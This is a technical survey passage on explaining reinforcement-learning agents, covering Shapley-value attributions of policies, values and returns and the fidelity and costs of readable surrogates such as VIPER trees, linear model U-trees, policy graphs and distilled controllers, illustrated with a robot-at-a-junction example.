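| Quantity divided | Share of each feature, first junction | Share of each feature, second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | 0.25 | 0.25 |
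| Return earned | 0 | 2.5 |
| Value estimate | −0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the agent turns and lowers its value estimate by 0.25, but does not affect the return. Anyone who read this drop as a reason for the agent's decision would wrongly conclude that the sign counted against turning right.

The three answers also differ in less artificial cases. Beechey and colleagues consider a Tic-Tac-Toe position in which the agent must block its opponent. Against a perfect opponent, an optimal agent always draws, so its value estimate is always zero and every square gets a share of zero. When they divide the agent's performance instead of its value estimate, the opponent's two marks get the largest shares. In a small version of Mastermind, a code-breaking game, one clue has a positive share in both the agent's next guess and its return, but a negative share in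 the value estimate. The clue helps the agent choose, but another possible clue would have revealed the whole code.

Beechey and colleagues agree with the objection to value-based explanations that a critic need not drive the actor. They argue that Shapley values of a value function explain neither behaviour nor performance, because the calculation never considers how the agent would act without a feature. Shapley values of the action probability explain the choice, and those of performance explain how the information behind the choice affects the return. Shapley values of the value estimate explain only a forecast, which an outside observer could equally have made.

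But even a share of the action probability needn't show what the network responds to. To calculate v(C), Beechey and colleagues average the policy over the states the agent visits in which the known features have the given values. In the example, the arrow and the distance always occur together, so the distance would get a share of 0.25 even if the car ignored it. If unknown features were instead filled in independently of the known ones, the shares for such a car would be 0.5 for the arrow and 0 for the distance. Beechey and colleagues mostly avoid this because it tests the policy on states that can't occur, such as a right arrow at 2 miles. But to find out whether the network uses the distance, we have to show it signs like that, even though its response may be unlike its normal behaviour.

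The shares of performance also depend on how a hypothetical agent would act if it knew only some of the features. In a taxi simulation, the passenger's destination had a negative share before pickup, because an agent that knew the destination but not the passenger's location would be more likely to drive to the destination too early. The real agent always knows both. *BXRL* (2026) proposes replacing the return in this calculation with any measure of the agent's behaviour, which could show, for example, how much a feature contributes to how often the robot turns left.

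### Accuracy and cost of approximate Shapley values

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires averaging over the states for every possible set of features. With 36 features, there are about 69 billion sets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, a method that trains networks to estimate the values instead.

To explain the policy, the first network receives a state with all features blanked out except those in a set C, and learns to predict the agent's action probabilities. States that differ only in the blanked features give the network the same input, so it learns the average of their action probabilities, which is v(C). A second network outputs a share for every feature. Training pushes the shares of the features in each set C to add up to v(C) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set, and a final correction spreads any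 remaining difference evenly over all the features. Explaining performance requires another network, which predicts the return when the agent lacks some features in one state.

Beechey and Şimşek compared the estimates with exact values in a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states. In the main test, which explained performance, the mean squared error of all three networks fell below 0.01 over 20 runs. An error of 0.01 would mean that estimates are typically off by 0.1, enough to make small shares unreliable. Errors also build up, because a network trained on another network's estimates is less accurate than one trained on exact values.

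In larger versions of the game, with 24 to 36 features, the first network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the second 0.7 to 0.8 million. These numbers hardly changed with the size of the game, although the largest version has at least 280 billion states. The accuracy in these larger versions is unknown because nobody can calculate the exact values. The second network's low training loss shows only that it agrees with the first. In a separate test on grids, the number of updates grew with the number of states, but not much with the number of features. Beechey and Şimşek did not record computing time.

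A variant that needs less training omits the first network. Whenever the second network needs v(C), the program picks one random state that matches the known features and uses the agent's action probability in that state. In the small game, this halved the total training and was as accurate as using exact values of v(C).

The networks can also be out of date if the agent is still learning. Beechey and Şimşek trained them alongside a DQN to explain its value estimates. When the networks were updated only once or twice for each update of the agent, their errors rose sharply as the agent improved, but with ten or more updates the errors stayed fairly low.

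## How are the outputs turned into readable rules?

A Shapley value shows how much a feature mattered in one state. To predict what the robot will do at the next junction, people need a rule, such as "if the charging point is on the right, go right". Researchers get such rules from surrogates that take features of the state as inputs.

### Imitating the actions

The simplest method is to run the agent for some episodes, record each state with the action the agent took there, and fit a decision tree to these pairs. Each branching point in a decision tree is a yes-or-no question about the state, and each end point, called a leaf, is an action. The fitting program tries many questions, keeps the one that best separates the actions, and repeats this within each of the two resulting groups.

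Suppose we record the robot at 100 junctions. At 80 of them nothing is unusual, and it goes left. Another 15 have a charging point in the right-hand corridor, the other 5 have a staircase on the left, and the robot goes right at all 20. The rule "right if there is a charging point on the right, otherwise left" matches 95 of the 100 choices, but it would send the robot down the stairs at the other 5. A rule based on the staircase would avoid this but match only 85 choices, so a decision tree limited to one test will use the charging point.

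*Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* uses plain imitation on agents that play from raw pixels. To get readable features, a program takes the most common colour in each frame as the background and joins neighbouring pixels of the same colour into sprites, such as a ball or a paddle. It records each sprite's position and calculates its velocity from the change since the previous frame. The agents used Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, so they had Q-values, but the decision trees learned only from the agents' actions.

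In cross-validation on 13 games, the trees' fidelity ranged from 74% in Boxing to 99% in Kung Fu Master. Fidelity fell in 12 of the 13 games when the emulator repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, which made play more varied. The researchers also trained trees on episodes that began with 0 to 24 idle moves and tested them on episodes that began with 25 to 29. Fidelity on these test episodes was often higher than in cross-validation, for example 99.5% instead of 79% in Space Invaders. A few extra idle moves may not change a game much, so this is weak evidence that the trees generalise. In Boxing, fidelity dropped to 58%, probably because the features don't describe where one object is relative to another.

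To check whether the trees relied on the same features as the agent, the researchers fitted an ensemble of 100 trees, found the sprites that most influenced its prediction, and replaced their feature values with values from other states. They chose the replacement that most weakened the ensemble's original prediction, without consulting the agent, and then gave the altered state to the agent. The agent's action changed in 72% of cases on average, ranging from 41% in Asterix to 95% in Ms Pacman. This is better evidence than fidelity alone, but the paper doesn't compare it with equally large changes to sprites that the trees ignored, so an agent that reacts to any strange frame would also score well.

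The top three levels of the Breakout tree all split on features of the paddle, and one pattern is that a paddle already moving left keeps moving left. Such a rule may predict well because the agent often repeats its previous action, but it doesn't show where the agent is steering the paddle. Trees like this show which situations go with which actions. A reader has to infer the preferences behind the actions, and can't tell whether the agent expected another action to be slightly worse or disastrous.

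### Copying the Q-values

That information is available if the surrogate copies the Q-values instead. Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, do this for DQNs. Their Linear Model U-Tree (LMUT) sorts states into cells by asking about features, like an ordinary decision tree, but each leaf contains a formula instead of an action:

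Q(s,a) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The x's are features of the state, and each leaf has its own weights w. Each action has a separate tree. To play, the surrogate calculates a Q-value for each action and chooses the action with the highest value.

The training data can come from the states the agent met while learning, labelled with the finished agent's Q-values. But many people only have access to the finished agent, and the early states come from bad play. Liu and colleagues therefore also let the finished agent play, at first with random moves that gradually give way to its own choices. The training program adjusts the formulas using small batches of data. When the error in a leaf no longer falls enough, the program splits the leaf with the question that produces the least variance in Q-values within each new leaf.

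The tests used three tasks: Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley; Cart Pole, where a cart balances a pole; and the game Flappy Bird. The LMUT came closer to the agent's score than the other tree methods on all three. In Cart Pole, the agent averaged 175.5, the LMUT 147.9 and the best competitor 100.5. Matching the Q-values more closely didn't guarantee better play. In Mountain Car, one competitor had less than half the LMUT's error but a worse score.

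This can happen because average error doesn't measure whether the surrogate ranks the actions correctly. If the robot's surrogate estimates left 0.6 too low and right 0.6 too high at the junction, its values are 4.4 for left and 4.6 for right, so it turns the wrong way.

The result is a list of cells with a Q-value for each action. In one Mountain Car cell, the car is moving slowly up the left-hand slope, and pushing right has the highest value, −29.4. In another, it is moving faster near the top of that slope, and pushing left has the highest value, −25.2, because the extra height will help it on the way back. Because a DQN picks actions by their Q-values, an accurate copy shows both which action it chooses and whether the alternatives were close or much worse. But the trees that learned from the finished agent's play had 229 to 453 leaves, far too many for a reader to take in as a whole.

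Liu and colleagues also rank the features by how much splitting on them reduces the variance of the Q-values, scoring a feature higher if it has large weights in the formulas. Velocity ranked first in Mountain Car and pole angle ranked first in Cart Pole, as one would expect. This ranking explains the level of the Q-values better than it explains the agent's choices. If a full battery raised the robot's Q-values from 5 and 4 to 50 and 49, battery charge would rank high without affecting which way the robot turned.

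### Giving costly mistakes more weight

In plain imitation, every wrong action counts the same. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, still fits a tree to the agent's actions, but uses the value estimates to decide how much each state counts. It repeats the following steps:

1. Run the agent in the first round, and the latest tree in every later round.
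2. Label each state reached with the action the agent would take there.
3. Add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new sample from all the examples, picking each state with probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a).
5. Fit a tree to the sample.

At the end, the method keeps the tree that performs best. The first three steps come from an older method called DAGGER. They are included because a small mistake can lead the tree into situations that the agent never reaches, and plain imitation provides no examples of them.

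The weights in step 4 change the tree for the robot's 100 junctions. In this example, the robot always takes the action with the higher Q-value, so V(s) is that Q-value. At the 80 ordinary junctions, left is worth 5 and right 4, so each has a weight of 1. At the 15 with a charging point on the right, left is worth 4 and right 5, so the weight is also 1. At the 5 with a staircase, left is worth −20 and right 4, so the weight is 24. The staircase junctions make up 5% of the original examples but about 56% of the new sample.

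| Single question in the tree | Choices matched, unweighted | Return lost over the 100 junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a charging point on the right? | 95 | 5 × 24 = 120 |
| Is there a staircase on the left? | 85 | 15 × 1 = 15 |

VIPER picks the staircase question, and its rule becomes "right if there is a staircase on the left, otherwise left". This rule controls the robot much better, but it is an incomplete description of the robot's preferences. It leaves out the charging point, which determined the robot's choice at 15 junctions, so a reader might think that charging doesn't affect the robot's choices. It also leaves out the number 24. The tree would have been the same if the staircase had been worth −200, so a reader can't tell how bad the agent expected the fall to be.

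Bastani and colleagues prove that the return lost by following a tree equals the total of V(s) − Q(s,a) over the states the tree visits, where a is the tree's action. This result justifies both running the tree and weighting by value. But the weight in step 4 uses the worst available action instead of the tree's action. For a DQN, the weight is identical to the importance score in HIGHLIGHTS. A junction with a staircase can therefore get a large weight even if the tree's only mistake there is to take a second-best action that is almost as good. The tree may use questions on a distinction that hardly affects the return.

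For agents with no Q-function, such as those trained by policy gradients, Bastani and colleagues use log π(a|s) instead. This is justified for soft-optimal agents, but PPO agents usually aren't soft-optimal. Their weights are computed without the critic and measure how one-sided the actor's probabilities are. A harmless junction where the robot goes left with probability 0.99 would get a weight of 4.6, while a dangerous one where the probability is 0.73 would get a weight of 1.

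VIPER's main advantage is that its trees are smaller than DAGGER's. For a version of Atari Pong with seven readable features, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that won every point, as the original DQN did, while DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAGGER needed 3,459. In a version of Cart Pole, a tree with three nodes (one question and its two answers) was enough to balance the pole. But the tree for a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, had 9,757 nodes and achieved a return of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the PPO agent it copied.

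Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer can check, but such trees may still be hard for a person to read. A reader can follow one path through the 385-leaf Pong tree to see which tests led to an action, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) doesn't count deep VIPER trees as interpretable because people can't work through them. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best available trade-off between size and performance. Some agents may have no good small tree, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that extracted trees perform poorly when a tree can't approximate the agent well.

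Checking the tree also doesn't establish anything certain about the agent. In a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests. A theorem prover then found a case in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle moves back and forth and misses it. Bastani and colleagues fixed the tree by adding a node at the top, and proved that the new tree never loses. The original network didn't fail in that case, so the flaw was in the tree and not the agent. The proof about the repaired tree doesn't apply to the network either.

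### Where the actions lead

The robot's preferences depend on where its turns take it, and a tree of actions doesn't show that. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) uses an abstract policy graph. Each node is a group of similar states, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another. A reader can follow the arrows to see where the agent is likely to end up, or whether it keeps returning to the same groups of states.

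The method needs a deterministic policy, a value function and a record of moves. It discards the moves that the current policy would not make and groups the remaining states by action, so all the states in which the robot goes left start out together. Within each group, it looks for features that make a difference to V. For a feature that is either absent (0) or present (1), the score is

I = (q₀ − q₁) √(p₀p₁)

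where q₀ and q₁ are the average values of V without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of states without and with it. Suppose V averages 8 in left-turn states with a charging point and 4 in the others, and half the states have one. The score is then 2 in absolute size. The program splits the group with the highest score on that feature, and continues until every score is below a threshold. It then counts how often moves lead from each group to every other group.

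The score is at most half the expected change in V when the feature is switched on or off, because it multiplies that change by a square root that is at most one half. Topin and Veloso describe the score as the expected change itself. Their threshold of 1 can therefore leave a difference of 2 or more inside a group.

One test of the method used PrereqWorld, a made-up production task in which an agent has to make an item out of parts that may need further parts. With 15 items, there are 32,768 combinations the agent may hold. Given records from 10% of the states in which the task was unfinished, the method was right more than 93% of the time about whether a feature mattered in a state, and given 80%, it was right 98.7% of the time. The graphs' predictions of later actions were consistently correct when production had no randomness, and slowly got worse with the number of steps when it did.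 As the number of states grew from 32 to about a billion, the number of groups grew by a smaller proportion than the number of items.

PrereqWorld suits the method unusually well. The policies and value functions came from an exact calculation instead of a neural network, and each step before the end carried a penalty of 1, so V was the expected number of steps remaining. In other tasks, states with similar values can lead to very different places. For example, a robot may go left in one state to reach a charging point and in another to deliver a parcel. If V is 5 in both states, the graph may put them in one node and hide the difference between the goals. Reward shaping could also change which states the graph groups together without changing what the robot does.

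The program first groups states by action, before it looks at any features, so each later split shows what makes one state where the robot turns left more valuable than another. It doesn't necessarily show why the robot turns left in those states and right in others. A graph is therefore more useful for learning where an agent tends to go than for explaining a particular turn. Topin and Veloso say other measures could replace V, and a measure of how similar the agent's future actions are would avoid the problem with the two goals, but would be harder to compute.

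### Adding rules where the critic's value is low

Trees get large partly because some agents choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to push a car. In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) divide the state space into regions and fit one linear formula for the action in each. The regions form a Voronoi diagram, meaning that each contains all the states closer to its central point than to any other region's.

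The method starts with one region and 100 episodes of the agent's play. It fits the formula to the agent's actions and then looks for states that need a new region, considering only those more than a minimum distance from the centre of their region. For each of these states, it uses the agent's critic to compute Q(s,a), where a is the action the formula gives in state s. It keeps the half or more with the lowest values, depending on the task, groups them into clusters, and makes the centre of each cluster the centre of a new region. Then it fits all the formulas again.

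Deproost and colleagues say the critic lets them judge how much worse the surrogate's actions are, but their algorithm ranks states by the raw Q-value of the surrogate's action, without subtracting it from the Q-value of the agent's own action. Suppose the robot's surrogate turns right at the junction, which has a Q-value of 4, where the agent would turn left, which has a Q-value of 5. The mistake is a loss of 1 in value. Elsewhere, the robot is far from any charging point with an almost empty battery. The surrogate takes the same action as the agent there, and its Q-value is 1. The algorithm ranks the second state as more in need of a new rule, although the surrogate makes no mistake in it. VIPER's weight doesn't have this problem because it compares two actions in the same state, and reward shaping can't change it for the same reason.

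The method still worked fairly well. The table shows average results over 20 runs for agents trained with TD3, an actor-critic method for continuous actions. The random version placed its new regions at random.

| Task | Return of agent | Return, critic version | Return, random version | Formulas, critic version | Formulas, random version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
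| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
| Bipedal Walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

The critic version needed far fewer formulas to reach similar returns, except on the walker, where both versions fell well short of the agent. It isn't clear how much of this reduction comes from the critic. Testing a version that kept the clusters but ignored the Q-values would help answer this, as would testing one that ranked states by how serious the surrogate's mistake was.

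The formulas themselves can be quite readable. In one run on Mountain Car, with only three regions, the formula for the middle region was

force = −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567

where x is the car's position and v its velocity. At the centre of this region, x = −0.573, a car at rest gets a force of −0.51 and moves left, up the nearer slope. Once it is travelling right at more than about 0.013, the force turns positive and speeds it up. On the right-hand slope, another formula simply pushes right with a force of 1. Together these give the familiar strategy of rolling back to gain momentum.

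The formulas describe how the car gets out of the valley but don't refer to value, so the reader has to guess that reaching the top is the goal. Deproost and colleagues also concede that the boundaries between regions may be too complex to offer any insight. They interpret clusters of small regions, such as those near the ground in Lunar Lander, as signs that the agent's behaviour is complicated there. Given how the algorithm ranks states, a cluster could also mean that the critic predicts little reward there whatever the lander does.

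### Weighting by profit

Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, address a similar problem differently. Their agent, trained with soft actor-critic, controls a simulated wind farm, using data from a real one off the Belgian coast. Every minute, it decides how far to deviate from the farm's promised power output. At the end of each 15-minute period, the farm earns money if its deviation helped balance the grid and pays if it made the imbalance worse.

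The surrogate is an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from single features and pairs of features:

action = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(zᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(zᵢ,zⱼ)

Here the z's are features such as the latest price estimate, and β₀ is a constant. A reader can plot each fᵢ as a curve and each fᵢⱼ as a heat map. Training minimises the weighted squared difference between the agent's action aᵢ and the surrogate's action âᵢ:

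L = (1/M) Σ ω(gᵢ)(aᵢ − âᵢ)²

M is the number of examples, gᵢ is the return that followed example i, and ω turns that return into a positive weight. Bruninx and colleagues use the observed returns, so a critic's errors don't affect the weights, but they mention that the critic's Q-values could replace gᵢ.

Raw returns would have been misleading because in some periods the farm produces less than promised and has to pay no matter what the controller does. The final model therefore uses the agent's profit relative to that of a simple controller that reacts only when the price crosses a threshold. This removes much of the profit or loss that no controller could have changed, which the Voronoi ranking still includes.

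With plain weights, the surrogate's average cost over the six-month test period was €0.63 per megawatt of capacity in each 15-minute period. Weighting by value lowered it to €0.58, although the overall fit to the agent's actions stayed the same (an R² of 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match). The errors apparently shifted to moments when they cost less. The average cost was €3.22 without control, €1.47 with the threshold controller and €0.21 with the original agent. Compared with no control, the value-weighted surrogate saved 82% and the agent saved 93%. The gain from weighting is small and comes from one test period.

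The curves helped identify odd behaviour. The surrogate cut power more sharply at prices between −€150 and −€200 per megawatt-hour than at prices just above or below that range. Bruninx and colleagues confirmed that the agent did the same. They then found that prices in this range were more likely to end up negative at settlement, perhaps because competitors with lower thresholds had not yet reacted. One can also break down a single decision by input. In one case, the surrogate reduced power by 35.2 megawatts. The negative price contributed most to the reduction, and a forecast of only a moderate surplus on the grid partly offset it.

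Both kinds of explanation describe what the controller responds to. They don't estimate what a different action would have earned, because the profits are used only during training. The surrogate's training also gives more weight to moments when the agent beat the threshold controller than to moments when it did worse, so the curves may leave out some of the agent's mistakes.

Bruninx and colleagues also deliberately removed some behaviour. An earlier surrogate, fitted without expert advice, raised the farm's output whenever the farm had already delivered more than promised in that period. This could mean continuing in the direction of a forecasting error regardless of what the grid needed, so they replaced the term with one that makes the response depend on the forecast error. The earlier surrogate had fitted the agent better, with an R² of 0.61, and had cost only €0.36. The change makes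 decisions easier to justify for an operator who runs the new surrogate in place of the agent, but the earlier curves, including the one the experts couldn't defend, are more useful for understanding what the agent learned.

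## How closely do readable surrogates match the agent?

The wind farm's final surrogate matched the agent less well than an earlier version did. That may not matter to an operator who plans to run the surrogate in the agent's place, but someone who reads its rules to understand the agent needs to know how often and where those rules are wrong about the agent.

### Measures of a match

The usual measure is fidelity, or action agreement. *ReShap* calculates it as

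F = (1/n) Σ 1[π̂(s) = π(s)]

where π(s) is the agent's action in state s, π̂(s) is the surrogate's, n is the number of states, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the agent samples its actions, comparing the surrogate with the agent's most probable action avoids the accuracy ceiling described earlier.

F also needs comparing with the floor, F₀, the score for always guessing the agent's commonest action. The share of the available improvement that a surrogate achieves is

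(F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

In the earlier example, the robot went left at 80 of the 100 junctions, so F₀ is 80%. The charging-point rule, which matched 95 choices, achieves 75% of the available improvement. The staircase rule, which matched 85, achieves 25%.

Fidelity also ignores what a mistake costs. The charging-point rule has the higher fidelity and sends the robot down the stairs. Bastani and colleagues' result about lost return offers one way to count the cost, using the agent's values in the states that the surrogate visits. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, uses the mirror image of that result:

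J(π) − J(π̂) = 1/(1−γ) · Σ d(s) A(s, π(s))

Here J is the expected return, the sum runs over the states where the agent and the surrogate disagree, and d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in s, with later steps discounted. A is the advantage of the agent's action according to the surrogate's own values, which is how much the surrogate would gain by copying the agent once and then returning to its own policy.

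The terms in this sum can cancel, because the surrogate may do better than the agent in some states and worse in others. Garrido-Merchán therefore also adds up their absolute values. One test used KeyDoor, a small grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. For agents whose training had stopped early, the surrogates' returns differed from the agents' by about 0.37, but the absolute values added up to about 0.74, so the difference in return hid much of the disagreement.

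Weighting errors by value misses preferences between equally good actions. If two corridors are equally good and the robot always takes the left one, a surrogate that always predicts right is not penalized, even though it is wrong every time. The exact calculation also requires a complete model of the environment. Larger tasks would have to use estimated values, which include the errors of learned critics.

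For agents that sample their actions, one can compare the whole distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is one option, and the total variation distance is simpler:

TV(s) = ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − π̂(a|s)|

The robot at the junction goes left with probability 0.73. A surrogate that always goes left matches the robot's most probable action but has a distance of 0.27. Two surrogates that go left with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 are almost identical, and their distances are 0.22 and 0.24, but F counts the first as a match and the second as a mistake. Like F, the distance doesn't measure the consequences of the actions.

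Researchers often let the surrogate act in the agent's place and report its return as a percentage of the agent's, 100 × J(π̂)/J(π). This tests whether the surrogate's rules work as a controller, but very different rules can earn the same return.

*From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) introduced the method now known as SILVER. It calculates Shapley values for the agent's action in each state and clusters the states by these values, with one cluster per action. It then fits a linear rule to states that lie between two clusters. In CartPole, the rules extracted from a DQN, a PPO agent and an A2C agent (A2C is another actor-critic method) all scored the maximum of 500 in ten test episodes. But the rules differ. When the cart is standing still, 0.5 to the right of the centre, and the pole leans left by 0.15 radians, the DQN's rule pushes right and the PPO agent's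 rule pushes left. Because both rules get the same score, the score can't be used to tell which agent a rule describes.

The share of the agent's return that a surrogate keeps also depends on where the designers set zero on the reward scale. A surrogate that earns 5 when the agent earns 10 keeps 50%. If every episode came with an extra reward of 10, they would earn 15 and 20, and the surrogate would keep 75% without acting any differently.

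### Why small errors compound

Suppose a surrogate agrees with the agent in 99% of the states the agent visits. If its errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of making no mistake over 100 steps. After a mistake, it may be in a state the agent never reaches, where another mistake is more likely.

Garrido-Merchán gives a worst-case limit on the damage:

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2R ε / (1−γ)²

R is the largest possible reward in one step, and ε is the share of time the agent spends in states where the surrogate disagrees with it. One factor of 1/(1−γ) appears because a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, and the other because the surrogate can go wrong at any step. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, a disagreement rate of 1% gives a limit of 200. Every return lies between −100 and 100, so no two policies can differ by more than 200 anyway, and 99% fidelity alone therefore guarantees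 nothing about return.

Most disagreements lower the return by much less than the worst case. With fully trained agents in KeyDoor, the surrogates disagreed with the agents 5% of the time. The worst-case limit on the difference in return was 994, but the actual difference was 0.073, in the surrogates' favour.

Mistakes do more harm in LunarLander, a simulated landing with four engine commands. Garrido-Merchán first fitted lists of rules only to states from the agent's own play. Fidelity rose as the rules became more detailed, but the lander kept crashing, with returns between −467 and −240. Adding the states that the rules reached, as DAGGER does, raised the return to as much as 155, compared with 221 for the agent. In Acrobot, where a jointed arm must swing upwards, the extra states made almost no difference, apparently because the arm can recover from a bad push. Rules with the same fidelity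 can therefore perform well in one task and fail in another.

### ReShap on three tasks

*ReShap* fits its decision trees and regressions to the recorded play of DQN, PPO and A2C agents in LunarLander and two Atari games, MsPacman and RoadRunner. For the Atari games, a network first compresses the screen into 16 numbers with no obvious meaning. LunarLander already has eight readable features, such as height, speed and angle. The table shows each surrogate's return as a share of its agent's.

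| Task and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |

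Linear regression fails because it treats actions as quantities, predicting the action's number and rounding to the nearest whole number. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. If the agent fires the left engine in half of a group of similar states and the right engine in the other half, the regression predicts 2 and fires the main engine, which the agent never did in those states.

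The table leaves out two Atari agents, both trained with A2C, that always took the same action. One took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded steps of MsPacman, and the other took action 4 in all 278,159 steps of RoadRunner. Because the action never varies, a decision tree fitted to either agent has a single leaf and no conditions. The records can't distinguish a network that ignores the screen from one that would change its action in a situation that never came up.

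Less extreme versions of this problem are harder to notice. The PPO agent's recorded play in MsPacman contains only four of the nine available actions. After three questions, its tree reaches a group of 76,141 states, and the agent took action 7 in 99.7% of them. Without knowing how often the agent took action 7 overall, readers can't easily tell how much those questions contributed.

*ReShap* also prints its trees only down to the third level, to keep them legible, but reports fidelity and return for the full trees. The printed trees are therefore simpler models whose fidelity is unknown.

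### Surrogates that outscore the agent

For the DQN agent in LunarLander, the decision tree agreed with the agent in 78.0% of states and logistic regression in 73.0%. The tree earned 45.6% of the agent's return, while logistic regression earned 198.4%. *ReShap* concludes that logistic regression clearly outperforms the tree here, and treats return as its main measure and fidelity as secondary.

Logistic regression is a sensible choice for someone who needs a controller, but its return of 198.4% of the agent's suggests that it explains the agent poorly. A perfect copy would earn the same as the agent on average, so a surrogate that earns nearly twice as much must act differently in situations that affect the return. A person who relied on it would expect much better landings than the agent can manage, and wouldn't learn why the agent does so badly. Measured by distance from 100%, the tree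 is off by 54.4 points and logistic regression by 98.4. The tree is then the better description on both measures, though not a good one.

The 198.4% is probably high partly because the DQN agent's return, the denominator, is small. *ReShap* describes the DQN and A2C agents as weaker than the PPO agent. If the linear surrogates lost similar amounts when they crashed, the percentages in the table imply that the DQN agent earned less than a fifth as much as the PPO agent. Twice the DQN agent's return would then be only about a third of the PPO agent's.

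In an earlier version of the method, higher fidelity also did not always mean higher return. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extended SILVER to Atari games by labeling each boundary state with the action the agent would take there. In MsPacman, a logistic regression fitted to a PPO agent agreed with it 82.9% of the time but scored poorly. In RoadRunner, a tree fitted to a DQN agent agreed with it only 54.7% of the time and scored slightly more than the agent.

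These surrogates had very little data. The method picks one boundary state for each pair of actions, which gives 36 states for the nine actions in MsPacman and 153 for the 18 in RoadRunner. These states lie between two clusters, so they may be unlike the states the agent usually meets. *ReShap* drops this selection and fits its surrogates to every recorded state.

### One favourite action on the power grid

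In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) studied a PPO agent that controls a simulated grid with 14 substations to prevent overloads. The agent has 219 possible actions, most of which change how equipment is connected inside a substation. They trained a decision tree with 100 leaves on data from states in which at least one line was carrying more than 85% of its limit. The tree agreed with the agent's most probable action in 78.3% of test states.

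The tree matches the agent's choice among 219 actions 78.3% of the time, but always guessing the same action could achieve most of that agreement. In the plotted top levels of the tree, one leaf contains 89.6% of the samples and predicts action 147, which rearranges a single substation. Dmitruka and Freivalds don't report how often a constant guess would match the agent, but we can work out a minimum. Even if the tree were right in all the other 10.4% of samples, 67.9 of the 78.3 points would have to come from that leaf. Always guessing action 147 would therefore match the agent at least 67.9% of the time, assuming that the leaf isn't divided further down and that the test states are distributed like the training states. The tree's other 99 leaves would then add at most 10.4 points, or 32% of the possible improvement over that guess.

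Dmitruka and Freivalds also trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 trees. Its fidelity was 63.3%, lower than the estimated fidelity of always guessing the same action. They suggest that contradictory labels lowered its fidelity, because they had recorded three randomly sampled actions for each state and these often differed.

Both surrogates nevertheless ran the grid better than the agent. Over 100 new episodes, the tree earned an average reward of 5,584 and the forest 5,581, compared with 4,530 for the agent and 1,821 for a controller that did nothing. The two surrogates each kept the grid going for the full three weeks in 59 episodes, and the agent did so in 37. The surrogates' returns were almost the same even though their fidelity differed by 15 points. A controller that always takes action 147 would be a useful further comparison.

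One proposed reason the surrogates performed better is that the agent was only partly trained and sampled its actions, so it sometimes took poor ones, while the surrogates always took their top-ranked action. Running the agent without sampling would test this. If it then scored as well as the tree, sampling would explain its lower score, and the gap wouldn't be evidence that the tree misdescribes which actions the agent ranks highest.

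A more direct reason to doubt the tree is that it seems to rely on different features from the agent. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of each feature to see how much each model depended on it. The agent depended mostly on how heavily the lines were loaded, above all line 11, while the tree depended mostly on how the equipment was connected. Shuffling can mislead when features are correlated, as they must be on a power grid, but the difference is large. The connections also partly reflect the agent's earlier actions, so the tree may be predicting the next action from previous ones, much as the Breakout tree did with the moving paddle. An engineer reading the tree would probably conclude that the agent checks the connections, when it mainly responds to the load.

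### Fidelity and the number of rules

Garrido-Merchán's surrogates are ordered lists of if-then rules, written in the programming language Prolog. The computer applies the first rule whose conditions hold. For tasks with numerical features, the method divides each feature into B bands, and the rules can only test which bands the current values fall into. More bands allow finer distinctions but tend to produce longer lists.

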